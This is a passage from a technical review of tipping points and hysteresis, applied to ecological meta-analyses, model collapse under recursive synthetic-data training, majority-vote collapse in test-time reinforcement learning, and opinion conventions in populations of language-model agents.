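In 2020, a team of ecologists tried to avoid the bias toward dramatic cases by using studies that had not been designed to find thresholds. They took 36 datasets from published meta-analyses, with 4,601 results from field experiments and observations on pressures such as warming, fertilizer and fishing. Each result compared a disturbed site with a control, using a measure such as biomass or the rate at which soil releases carbon dioxide.

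The team ran three statistical tests on each dataset:

- Did the response change as the pressure increased? It did in 23 of the 36 datasets.
- Did the spread of responses change with the pressure, as it might if some sites had crossed a threshold? It did in eight, but only three showed the pattern that a threshold would produce.
- Did the responses form two separate groups? They did in none.

The team concluded that thresholds are rarely detectable in such data and that environmental policy should not depend on them. It did not rule out thresholds, and in its simulations moderate noise was enough to hide two groups of responses.

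This can happen easily. Two equally large, normally distributed groups with the same standard deviation form two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. On the team's logarithmic scale, halving the biomass is a change of 0.69, so two peaks would appear only if the standard deviation within each group was below 0.35, a factor of about 1.4. In the pooled data, typical responses were 1.5- to 2-fold, but the extremes were more than fivefold even under the weakest pressures.

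The team also did not look for hysteresis, because it compared sites under different pressures and did not follow any site as the pressure rose and fell. It did not study changes in which species were present either. It thought thresholds were unlikely to be more common in those changes, but noted that species can compensate for one another. If seaweed replaced coral, for example, total biomass might change much less than the community did.

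Four other researchers replied in 2021 that pooling sites with different thresholds makes each one harder to detect, and that there is still good evidence for thresholds in particular ecosystems. They added that people can act on a threshold without knowing exactly where it is. In behavioural experiments, knowing that a threshold existed was enough to make people who shared a resource more careful.

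The original team answered that participants in those experiments had been told that a threshold existed, which managers of real ecosystems rarely know. In practice, it argued, limits tend to become targets, as when governments set fishing quotas at the top of the range that scientists recommend. It also pointed out that studies that find no threshold are hard to publish, so nobody knows how many have been done. This is a strong objection to estimating how common thresholds are from a list of confirmed cases, but it does not weaken the evidence for any well-tested case.

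Others have objected that the pooled experiments were short, rarely lasting more than tens of generations. *Special feature*, a summary of papers on long-term ecological records, points to several past reorganizations of ecosystems that are visible in sediments. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* accepts that thresholds are hard to predict but considers threshold responses common, because some ecosystems absorb a lot of damage before their functioning declines. Both patterns can occur without a second stable state. An ecosystem can reorganize because its climate has changed, and a forest that keeps growing normally until it has lost half its trees may retrace the same path as it recovers.

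### Reviews since 2021

Recent reviews describe the same gaps. *Tipping points in freshwater ecosystems* (2023) mapped the available research, this time including laboratory experiments and sediment records. Most studies lasted less than a year, and few examined whether a change could be reversed. The review did not formally assess the validity of each study, so it gives no pass rate to compare with the 2005 figure.

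Harper, Carrier-Belleau and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in tipping points research across freshwater, marine, and terrestrial ecosystems*, reduced 85 questions from specialists to 18 research priorities. One priority concerns how reversibility affects decisions, and they note that whether a shift can be reversed at all is uncertain in many systems. Paige and colleagues list seven kinds of ecosystem that researchers have proposed as examples of multiple stable states, but report that researchers still debate which ones definitely qualify. They consider fully controlled experiments largely infeasible in the field, because the systems are too large and deliberately degrading them raises ethical and conservation problems.

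### A base rate for new claims

None of these tallies estimates what share of the world's ecosystems have alternative stable states. Some biases make the pass rate too high, because researchers tend to choose systems they expect to be bistable and journal editors prefer positive results. Others make it too low, because slow systems are rarely tested for long enough and an experimenter can easily miss the range of the driver in which both states exist. There is no good way to tell which biases are larger.

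The tallies are more useful as a starting point for judging a new claim. Many claims have never been suitably tested, and 38% of the conclusive experiments found no second state. Among conclusive field experiments, the share was two-thirds. A starting probability between one-third and one-half therefore seems reasonable for a claim that a natural system has tipped, before considering evidence about that particular system.

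Even an inconclusive study can somewhat change the probability that a system is bistable. Suppose that probability starts at one-third, and the system has not recovered from a disturbance after half a turnover. In the invented example above, four of the ten systems with one stable state had not recovered by the time observation ended. If that rate applies here, and a bistable system would certainly not have recovered, the probability rises to 56%, which is still far from establishing that the system is bistable.

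The lack of a positive result has even less effect on the probability that a system is bistable. In the same example, only three of the ten bistable systems produced a positive result. If the starting probability is one-half, the lack of one lowers it only to 41%. Recovery from a large disturbance would be much stronger evidence against a second state, so critics of a claim need to distinguish a system that failed a test from one that nobody has tested properly.

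The percentages do not apply to economies, languages or computer systems, which were not in the sample. Tests of those systems can still be inconclusive for the same reasons, because the reasons come from the logic of the tests rather than the biology. In any system, an observer can stop too early, compare two states under different conditions, or look for a return while the original cause is still present.

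A missing test should count more against a claim when the test would be easy to run. Researchers can copy a computer program exactly, start the copies from different states, and run them for many generations in a short time, so the difficulty of fieldwork does not excuse an untested claim that such a system has two stable states. Whole societies are more like whole ecosystems, which turn over slowly and have no spare copies. Schröder and colleagues found only two experiments on whole ecosystems, both in shallow lakes. One was negative and the other inconclusive. Claims about societies can therefore be expected to lack a conclusive test, and that lack is little evidence of whether they are true.

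## Model collapse from training on synthetic data

Model collapse is the loss of quality or diversity in generative models when developers train them, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. Researchers can test for it on exact copies of a model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate training on such output causes "irreversible defects". The tails of the data, meaning its rare cases, disappear first.

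If collapse is a tipping point in the ecologists' sense, a healthy model and a collapsed one should both be able to persist under the same conditions. The natural choice of driver is the share of fresh real data in each training round, and the state variable is some measure of diversity.

### Three set-ups and a dispute

Under *replacement*, each generation trains only on the previous generation's output. Under *accumulation*, developers keep all earlier data and add each round's synthetic data to it. In the third set-up, developers mix synthetic data with a fixed share of fresh real data in every round.

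Shumailov and colleagues mainly studied what happens when synthetic text replaces real text. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a synthetic dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. The first model's perplexity was 34, and training on synthetic text alone raised it by 20 to 28 points in later generations. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly.

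Gerstgrasser and colleagues, however, reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data. The two results are compatible because they come from different set-ups. Researchers also use "collapse" to mean different things, and the paper lists at least four, including test error that grows without limit and output that concentrates on one or a few types.

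Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, kept all the real photographs in an image model's training set and added a growing pool of synthetic ones. Image quality and diversity still fell over about six generations, though more slowly than with synthetic images alone. This result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser's team, since error can rise for six generations and then level off.

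### A Gaussian example

Suppose the model is a normal distribution and the real data have a variance of 1. Each generation estimates the mean and variance from n = 100 samples of the previous generation's output. The standard variance estimate is 1% too low on average because it measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies slightly closer to the points than the true mean does. The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1% per generation and reaches 37% of its true value after 100 generations. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with high variance pull up the average.

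Correcting the 1% bias doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, because the random errors of successive rounds multiply. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) showed that this happens from any starting mean and variance. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or developers retain it. If the sample doubles every round from 100, for instance, the expected losses are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, totaling only about 2%.

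Now let 10 of the 100 samples in each round be fresh real data. Ignoring drift of the mean, the expected variance v follows

v(next) = 0.99 · (0.1 + 0.9v)

The variance settles at v = 0.91, and each round closes about 11% of the remaining gap, whether the variance starts above or below that value. A badly collapsed model with a variance of 0.01 recovers to 0.82 after 20 rounds and 0.90 after 40. If the mean drifts too, the variance still has only one resting value, but it rises to about 0.95.

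| Fresh share | Variance at rest | Rounds to halve the distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 34 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 1 |

Every row has one stable state, and its position shifts smoothly with the fresh share. Ecologists would call this a phase shift. The response is steep near zero, where the first 1% of fresh data restores half the variance, but it has no fold. Recovery is also slow near zero. After five rounds with 1% fresh data, a collapsed model would have closed only a tenth of the gap, and an observer who stopped there might conclude that the damage was permanent.

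Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, behave similarly in theory. They normally stop just before all the noise is gone, and *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that this alone makes the output drift from the real data. If the models learn without error, each share of fresh data has exactly one limiting distribution. This limit changes smoothly from slightly blurred real data, when nearly all the data is fresh, to pure noise as the fresh share approaches zero. With a fresh share of 10%, the distance to the limit shrinks by at least 5% each round.

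The guarantee is weaker for real models, which make learning errors. If each round's error stays below some bound, the model ends up within a certain distance of the ideal limit. At a fresh share of 10%, that distance can be almost 20 times the error bound, so two different stable states could both lie within it. The same team's *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that, when errors are small, the effect of an error made m rounds ago shrinks by a factor of (1 − fresh share)²ᵐ. With 10% fresh data, ten rounds reduce it to 12% of its original size. A system in which the effects of past errors fade this way has no hysteresis, but the result doesn't cover collapsed models, because their errors are large.

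### A pool that remembers

Accumulation limits the Gaussian model's loss of variance even without fresh data. If all batches have 100 samples, the batch added in round t makes up 1/t of the pool, so errors in later batches have less effect. The expected loss of variance approaches 1% × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 1.6%.

The same inertia slows recovery. Suppose a pool has already degraded and a share p of every new batch is real, but nobody can tell which samples are real. The distance between the pool's average and the true average then falls roughly as the pool's size to the power of −p. To halve that distance, the pool has to grow fourfold at p = 0.5 and about a thousandfold at p = 0.1.

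Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for pools that begin with real data. They multiply the real share of each batch by the batch's weight in the pool, and prove that the model converges to the true distribution if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite. Any fixed positive share is enough, and so is one that shrinks slowly. But convergence can be arbitrarily slow when most new data is synthetic. A degraded pool is therefore a slow variable, like phosphorus in a lake's sediment, and could keep models poor for a very long time even without a second stable state.

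### Lost categories

Under replacement, some losses are permanent. If a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, a category with a 1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and once it is absent no later generation can produce it. Categories disappear until only one is left. Each category's chance of being the last one left equals its share in the original data, so identical replicates end in different permanent states and would appear to pass the test for random divergence.

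Yet the system has no positive feedback. On average, a category's share in the next round equals its share in this one, whether that is 1% or 90%, so there is no threshold and no pull towards 0% or 100%. The test that separated yeast from water fleas was to put back a few individuals. If one example of a lost category is put back among 100, it isn't pushed towards extinction as sparse yeast is. It will usually vanish again by chance, but one time in a hundred it will take over completely.

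Adding a little real data each round also brings the category back. With 10 real samples a round, a category with a true share of 1% has an 87% chance of reappearing within 20 rounds. The permanent states exist only when no real data is added.

Whether a category counts as lost can depend on how researchers measure it. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training*, retrained models on small images of clothing and bags. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. They judge failure only by the final round, because a category that dips earlier can recover when fresh data keeps arriving.

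### Where a second basin could come from

Some theorems are compatible with two stable states. Bertrand and colleagues prove that retraining on a mix of real and synthetic data is stable if the share of real data is large enough and the first model is close enough to the real data. The theorem doesn't cover a model that starts far from the real data. That model might still recover, since the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

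However, a collapsed model could plausibly get stuck. In their set-up, each generation starts from its predecessor's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and moves to the nearest local optimum. A neural network can have many local optima, so a collapsed model could stay near a bad one even when a new model trained on the same data would find a good one.

Curation by the model itself could add the positive feedback that the Gaussian example lacks. In an invented case, all real examples are good, and x is the share of the model's outputs that are good. The model filters its own training data by drawing three outputs and keeping one of whichever kind, good or bad, is in the majority. The output it keeps is good with probability 3x² − 2x³. With a share p of fresh data, the next generation has

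x(next) = p + (1 − p)(3x² − 2x³)

A perfect model, with x = 1, stays perfect at any p, but if p is below 1/9, there is a second stable state. At p = 0.1 it lies at x = 1/6, and the unstable threshold is at x = 1/3. A model that starts with 40% good outputs recovers fully, while one that starts with 30% falls to 17%. Without the filter, both would recover. The system shows hysteresis, because raising the fresh share above 1/9 for long enough lets the bad model recover, and it then stays good after the share returns to 0.1.

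Real self-curation may not work like this. A model that writes mostly bad text might still recognize good text, in which case its filter would counteract collapse. Selection by a suitable outside measure can also help. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) compared ways of choosing 40,000 training images from a mixed pool of real and synthetic ones. Choosing by an entropy measure gave a much better model than choosing at random.

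Human curators with fixed tastes don't complete the feedback loop in the same way, because a change in the model doesn't change their preferences. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) study a process in which people pick one of K outputs and their choices are mixed with reference data for the next round. They prove that the process has a single limit if the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two outputs and 90% for ten.

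These percentages are not tipping points. In a simple case, there are two kinds of output, and curators choosing between two candidates favour the first kind with a fixed probability. The curve that gives the first kind's next share from its current share bends in only one direction, and it has a single resting point at any positive reference share, as long as the reference data contains both kinds. The system therefore does not tip below 50%, although the method of proof fails there.

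### Is recovery "nearly impossible"?

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that once a model has collapsed in a self-consuming loop, recovery is "nearly impossible". They cite the 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues for irreversibility, but cite no experiment on recovery. In the language-model experiments in the published version, Shumailov and colleagues either gave later generations none of the original text or gave each of them 10% of it. They did not test whether a collapsed model recovers when the original text is restored.

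The statement is true of a closed loop, since nothing inside it can restore a lost category. But in a closed loop the cause of the decline is still present, and a developer who has kept the original data can train a new model from scratch. Collapse would be a tipping point only if a collapsed model stayed collapsed at a share of fresh data that keeps a healthy model healthy. The Gaussian example and the theory of diffusion models without learning errors both contradict this.

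Xie and Hu also say that stability depends on "where we start". They argue that each round begins with slightly thinner tails than the last, so losses compound. But a system with only one stable state can decline in the same way.

Other parts of a training pipeline can make a loss last longer. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines a statistical step that discards seemingly irrelevant variables before model fitting. When earlier models supply the labels, this step can discard variables that matter, and no later fit to the remaining variables can make up for them. Repeating the step with real labels could recover the variables, so the loss is permanent only if developers never revisit the selection.

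### A test from two starting points

A divergence test would settle the question for a given kind of model. Experimenters would retrain a healthy model and a collapsed one with the same architecture, using the same share of fresh data and the same number of samples per round, to see whether they converge.

The test needs two versions. In one, every generation starts from new random weights, so earlier generations can affect later ones only through the synthetic data. In the other, each generation inherits its predecessor's weights. If the models stay apart only when they inherit weights, the inherited weights are the obstacle, and training from scratch would remove it. If they stay apart even when each generation starts from new weights, the data loop itself has two stable states, and developers would need to temporarily raise the share of fresh data or replace the synthetic data. Neither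 version should include a pool of old data, which could keep the models apart for thousands of rounds.

*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that could serve as the state variable for text. It is calculated by converting a model's sentences into vectors and measuring how much of the available space they fill. The value drops sharply when a model repeats itself, and researchers can calculate it from the outputs alone. The Gaussian example roughly indicates how long to run the test. The gap between the two models shrinks to 1% of its original size in 40 rounds when the fresh share is 10%, but takes about 230 rounds when the fresh share is 1%. Experimenters should include low shares, because a second state like the one in the self-curation example would exist only at low shares.

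Alemohammad and colleagues have run part of this test, with restarted weights. In one experiment, they trained a first Gaussian model on either 100 or 1,000 real samples, then trained each later model on 100 fresh real samples and 900 synthetic ones. In another, they trained a first diffusion model of handwritten digits on either 2,000 or 3,000 real images, then trained each later model on 2,000 fresh images and 2,000 synthetic ones. In both experiments, the distance between the output and the real data soon became the same regardless of the first model. A single stable state should produce this result, although two models can be equally far from the real data and still differ from each other.

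The 2026 experiments vary the share of fresh data but not the starting point. Khelifa and colleagues retrained image models for eight generations with five different shares of fresh data, from 10% to 90%, always beginning with real data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a language model retrained on radiology reports for four generations with 0, 25, 50 or 75% real text. Every run began from the same first model.

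Alemohammad and colleagues also started only with healthy models. If a second basin exists, first models trained on 2,000 and 3,000 digits probably both lie outside it, so their convergence is weak evidence on whether a collapsed model would recover. Starting the same digit experiment from a late generation of a replacement run would test that directly, and repeating it with inherited weights would test the set-up in which a second state seems most likely.

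## Hysteresis in training runs and in groups of AI agents

Nobody has yet restarted the model-collapse experiments from a badly collapsed model. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, ran the equivalent test on a different kind of collapse, in which a language model learns from its own majority vote. They started runs from both states and also moved the driver up and down.

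### A model that learns from its own majority

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model without the person or program that normally marks answers right or wrong. The model answers the same question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. This creates a positive feedback that makes the common answer more common, until the model gives it almost every time. If that answer is wrong, the right one can disappear from the model's samples, and then even a perfect checker could not pick it out.

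Developers try to prevent this with *exploration*, meaning any part of the training that keeps the answers spread out. In the simplest case that Hwang and Hwang analyse, a question has n possible answers and the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ. The reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, which is also pᵢ. Exploration pulls every probability toward 1/n with strength c:

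dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

Here S is the average reward, so an answer becomes more probable if its reward is above average. The driver is c, and the state variable is M, the probability of the leading answer.

Suppose that all the answers are almost equally likely and one is ahead by a tiny amount ε. The reward increases this lead at a rate of ε/n, while exploration reduces it at a rate of cε. An even spread is therefore stable only if c is greater than 1/n. A state with one leading answer, and the rest equal, can persist only where

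c = M(1 − M)·n/(n − 1)

The right side is largest at M = 1/2, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)). Above this value of c, no collapsed state exists.

With ten answers, the two boundaries are c = 0.10 and c = 0.28. The model always collapses below 0.10 and always spreads out above 0.28. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point. At c = 0.2, for example, the equation gives M = 0.76 for the collapsed state and M = 0.24 for the unstable threshold, so a model whose leading answer starts at 20% spreads out, and one whose leading answer starts at 30% collapses.

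### Runs from broad and collapsed starts

Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions. They estimated the reward from 16 samples per question, which lowers the predicted boundaries to 0.0875 and 0.2431. They prepared a broad and a collapsed version of the model, in which the leading letter had an average probability of 11% and 99.8%, respectively. Then they trained both for 300 steps at several values of c. The table gives the average probability of the leading letter in their first set of runs.

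| Exploration c | Predicted collapsed state | Predicted threshold | End of run from broad start | End of run from collapsed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.93 | none | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.26 | none | none | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The evidence for two stable states is fragile even in the row for 0.14, where it looks clearest. Nine runs at this value began from the broad start, with different random seeds and learning rates, and six collapsed. Some of those six had stayed broad for as long as 280 steps, so the three that did not collapse may only have been long transients.

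The row for 0.18 is more informative, although the collapsed model escaped there, contrary to the prediction. When the experimenters cut the learning rate to about a third, the collapsed model stayed collapsed in all three runs and ended between 0.68 and 0.77, close to the predicted 0.75. The broad model stayed broad at every learning rate they tried, so the experiment passes the test for divergence. Hwang and Hwang suggest that the early escapes happened because all the questions share the same parameters, whereas the theory treats each question separately. Because of this sharing, the 64 questions also don't count as 64 replicates. In most runs that collapsed, the model settled on the same letter for every question.

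A training run has no individuals to replace, so the turnover criterion needs a substitute. A reasonable one is the time the model takes to move between the two states when nothing prevents it. The experimenters produced each starting version in ten steps or fewer, so 300 steps is at least 30 times as long. The collapsed state also differs from an empty flask, because exploration raises the probability of every missing letter at each step, even if the model never samples it.

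The experimenters also ran a version of the test for discontinuity. Over 900 steps, they raised c from 0.14 to 0.30 for the collapsed model and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.06 for the broad one. In four pairs of runs, the collapsed model spread out at 0.240 to 0.243, almost exactly at the predicted fold. The broad model collapsed at 0.103 to 0.119 as c fell, somewhat before the predicted 0.0875. The hysteresis loops were 0.121 to 0.140 wide, narrower than the predicted 0.156, as one would expect if noise pushed the model over the threshold a little early. If the model had merely lagged behind the changes in c, both shifts would have come late and the loops would have been wider than predicted.

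Test-time reinforcement learning normally rewards only the most common answer. With that reward, the predicted boundaries for the same set-up are 0.363 and 0.766. Two pairs of runs again produced loops, but these were only about 40% and 50% as wide as predicted.

### Where practice departs from the theory

A second experiment trained a small neural network for 6,000 steps to choose among 256 ordered actions. Both states persisted in most cases when c was between 0.20 and 0.26. Below that range, the outcome depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns each training signal into a change in the network's weights. At c = 0.18, the network collapsed in 62% of its input situations with AdamW and in none with plain gradient descent. The training signal near the broad state was mostly noise. Plain gradient descent takes small steps when the signal is weak, but AdamW keeps its steps about the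 same size, so it is more likely to cross the threshold by chance. The choice of optimizer therefore changed how much exploration the network needed in practice to avoid collapse, although it did not move the predicted folds.

Another common step in training can remove the second state. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, divides the rewards for each group of answers by their spread. When Hwang and Hwang did this to the rewards but not to the exploration term in the small network, broad and collapsed starts ended at almost the same place for every value of c. When they divided both, the two states returned. The network had a positive feedback in both versions, so the feedback alone was not enough to produce alternative stable states.

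In the experiment closest to real use, a model with 1.5 billion parameters worked on 128 free-form mathematics problems, with a bonus for rare answers as the exploration term. Without the bonus, the model had collapsed after 200 steps on 66 to 79% of the problems that the researchers could assess. With a large enough bonus, added before the division by the spread, it had collapsed on at most 2%. The bonus raised the share of problems with a correct answer among 32 samples from 56% to 71%, but lowered the share of individual answers that were correct from 48% to 37%.

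This experiment does not test for a second state, because every run began with a broad model. The theory also predicts that a bonus added at this point creates no range in which both states are stable. The results show that enough exploration can prevent collapse in free-form answers, but not that a collapsed model would need even more to recover.

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, finds folds in theory in another part of training. A mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which expert handles each input. If the router becomes more likely to choose an expert each time it uses it, one expert can end up with most of the work. With two experts, the difference y between their scores follows

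dy/dt = a·tanh(y/2T) − γy + h

where a is the strength of reinforcement, γ the rate of forgetting, T the randomness of the choice and h an outside preference for one expert. With γ = T = 1 and a = 4, there are two stable states when h is between −1.07 and 1.07. Kiselev also moved h up and down while training a very small model, and the two directions gave different results. But the experts had simply swapped roles, which is possible because either expert can do either job. The calculation is sound, but the trained example adds little evidence that a useful model could get stuck in a worse state.

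### A claim about preference training

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports hysteresis in direct preference optimization, a more common kind of training, but on much weaker evidence. This method trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A setting, β, scales the preference term, and Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure on the model.

The experiment compared two routes to β = 0.01 in Mistral-7B. The first was 200 training steps at 0.01, and the second was 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Afterwards, the average score on three logic questions was +0.29 for the first route and −0.12 for the second. A positive score means the model favours correct answers.

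Pollanen repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and the second route did worse each time. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the ranking of the differences, gave p = 0.0625. The Wilcoxon test can't give a lower two-sided value with five pairs, so the higher figure reflects the small number of seeds, not disagreement among them. The two routes probably lead to different scores after these numbers of steps.

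The second route was also twice as long, so the difference may not come from β. If logic scores decline with further training at any β, the second route would have ended lower even with β at 0.01 throughout. The comparison did not include a 400-step control run at 0.01, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

Pollanen also did not test whether the scores had stopped changing. Suppose the score has only one stable value at each β, −1 at the higher setting and 1 at the final one, and moves 63% of the way towards that value in 200 steps. On the first route, the score rises from 0 to 0.63. On the second, it first falls from 0 to −0.63 and then rises to 0.40. The second route ends lower, as in the experiment, but the two scores would differ by only 0.004 after another 800 steps at the final setting. Slow relaxation could therefore explain the result without hysteresis.

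Pollanen compares the loss to the hardening of worked metal and concludes that lowering β does not reverse it under this protocol. But 200 steps may be too short for a reversal, and the experiment passes none of the four tests. A suitable test would train one copy at a high β and another at a low β for the same number of steps, then continue training both at β = 0.01 until their scores level off. Each step used only four pairs of answers, so even a run ten times as long would be small for model training. The lack of such a test therefore counts against this claim more than it would against a similar claim about a lake.

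The paper's other evidence for a "phase transition" is that the logic score was positive only in a narrow band of β. In the main series, with one run per setting, the score was +0.16 at β = 0.008, −0.06 at 0.009 and +0.04 at 0.010. At a nearby setting, scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so much of this pattern could be chance. Pollanen acknowledges that the sign can change from seed to seed and presents the physics terms as a way of organizing the results, without claiming a mechanism.

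### Conventions and committed agents

In a group of agents, conformity can create positive feedback. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), language-model agents played the naming game. Two agents at a time each chose a name, and both gained points if the names matched. The agents remembered only their recent interactions and got no reward for agreement across the whole group, but the group still settled on a shared name.

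The researchers then introduced committed agents, which always used a different name, and found that a large enough minority could overturn the convention. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model. They compare this with 25% in an experiment on human groups and 10 to 40% in theoretical models.

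Critics argued that the behaviour could not be distinguished from data leakage, since the models could have learned about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the game as a standard experimental set-up and cites the tipping results. The objection matters little to the question of stable states, because agents that learned a game in training can still form a group with two stable conventions, though it matters more for predictions about unfamiliar tasks.

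A more serious gap is that committed agents act as a press, a disturbance that continues for as long as they remain, so experimenters also have to show that both conventions last without them.

Passaro and colleagues' simulations provide much of this evidence. The simulated agents followed rules extracted from four language models. These rules give the probability of choosing each of two words after any sequence of five interactions. Each group had 10,000 agents, all of which began with memories of only one word. The researchers tested both words in 11 pairs, such as "tall" and "short", with 200 runs for each share of committed agents. They defined the critical share as the smallest at which at least half the runs changed to the other word. The table gives the median critical share when any two agents could meet.

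| Model | Committed share needed to overturn the group's preferred word | Share needed to overturn the other word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% |

If the critical share is above zero for both words in a pair, groups that start with either word usually keep it without any committed agents, which passes the test for divergence. The researchers allowed up to 100,000 rounds, and an agent's whole memory turns over in two or three, since it takes part in about two interactions per round. With the Llama rules, however, groups that began by agreeing on "short" abandoned the word even when no agent was committed to "tall", so that convention was not stable.

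The critical share also depends on the committed agents' positions in the network. In networks where a few agents had many connections, the median critical share was 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if they held random ones, and 35% if they held the least-connected ones.

The critical share of committed agents can also depend on how long the experiment runs. In a simpler model from *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), committed agents moved around a network while the others copied the majority near them. In many configurations, the committed agents always won if they had enough time. A critical share measured in a short run may therefore reflect how fast a group changes rather than a fold at that value.

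### Adding agents and taking them away

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran the missing pulse experiment in groups of 50 agents. They used nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the other agents' opinions and stated which opinion it supported. Agents had no memory and received no reward.

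Let m be the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. The researchers found that the average behaviour of almost all the models fitted

dm/dt = tanh[C(m + h)] − m

with time in suitable units. C measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own preference for the first opinion. Two stable states are possible only if C is greater than 1, so that the pull of the majority is steep enough, as with nutrient recycling in the lake model. At C = 2, they exist when h is between −0.27 and 0.27. With h = 0.1, the stable states are at m = 0.97 and −0.93, and the threshold is at −0.20. The agents slightly prefer the first opinion, but the group will settle on the second if more than about 60% hold it at the start.

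In one example, agents running on Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The researchers ran 25 simulations from each of seven starting mixtures of the two opinions. Groups that began evenly split always settled on self-identification, while almost all those that began with 90% support for biological sex classification stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups always ended up supporting renewables. The paper calls a group "misaligned" if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split, whether or not that opinion is wrong or harmful.

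More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the bistable range for Gemma, about 60% for a Gemini model, and 30% for a ChatGPT model. To check these estimates, the researchers started groups with 95% support for the less preferred opinion, testing 20 pairs per model with ten runs per pair. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed with the less preferred opinion from those for which they returned to the preferred one.

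In the pulse experiment, the researchers added 35 agents who always supported the second opinion on gender to a group of 50, then removed them. The original agents kept the new opinion. In the energy example, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The gender result meets the test for non-recovery. Together with the runs from different starting mixtures, it is good evidence for alternative stable states in some of these groups.

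The hysteresis loop is less conclusive on its own. The researchers changed the number of committed agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back, in three cycles. The group changed opinion at different points in the two directions. But at each setting, the group had only 50 steps to settle, followed by 25 for measurement. If each step is one agent's update, as in the main experiment, all 50 agents need about 225 steps on average to reconsider at least once. Each setting lasted about a third of that, so lag could account for part of the loop, and a slower sweep would show how much. Across models and opinions, however, the observed shifts came close to the folds calculated from C and h, which lag alone would not explain.

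### When committed agents fail to take over

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, that committed agents fragment a group instead of capturing it. The study measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's confidence, then used these measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Up to 10% of the agents were committed to 95% confidence in the claim.

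These committed agents moved the group's average confidence by at most 0.15, but they often prevented consensus. The share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17% with one model and from 100% to zero with another. Dhayalkar counted a run as consensus if the standard deviation of confidence was below 0.12, which could exaggerate the fragmentation if the calculation included the committed agents. For example, if 90% of a group agrees on exactly 50% confidence and the committed 10% stays at 95%, the standard deviation is 0.135, so the run doesn't count as consensus even though all the other agents agree.

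The tasks differ in ways that could produce opposite results. In the naming game, both agents lose points for a mismatch, so an agent has a reason to follow the majority. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, each agent sees the whole majority at once. Dhayalkar's agents hear from one other agent at a time, have no incentive to agree, and can change their confidence slightly without switching sides. A 10% share would also have been too small to overturn most of the conventions in the table above.

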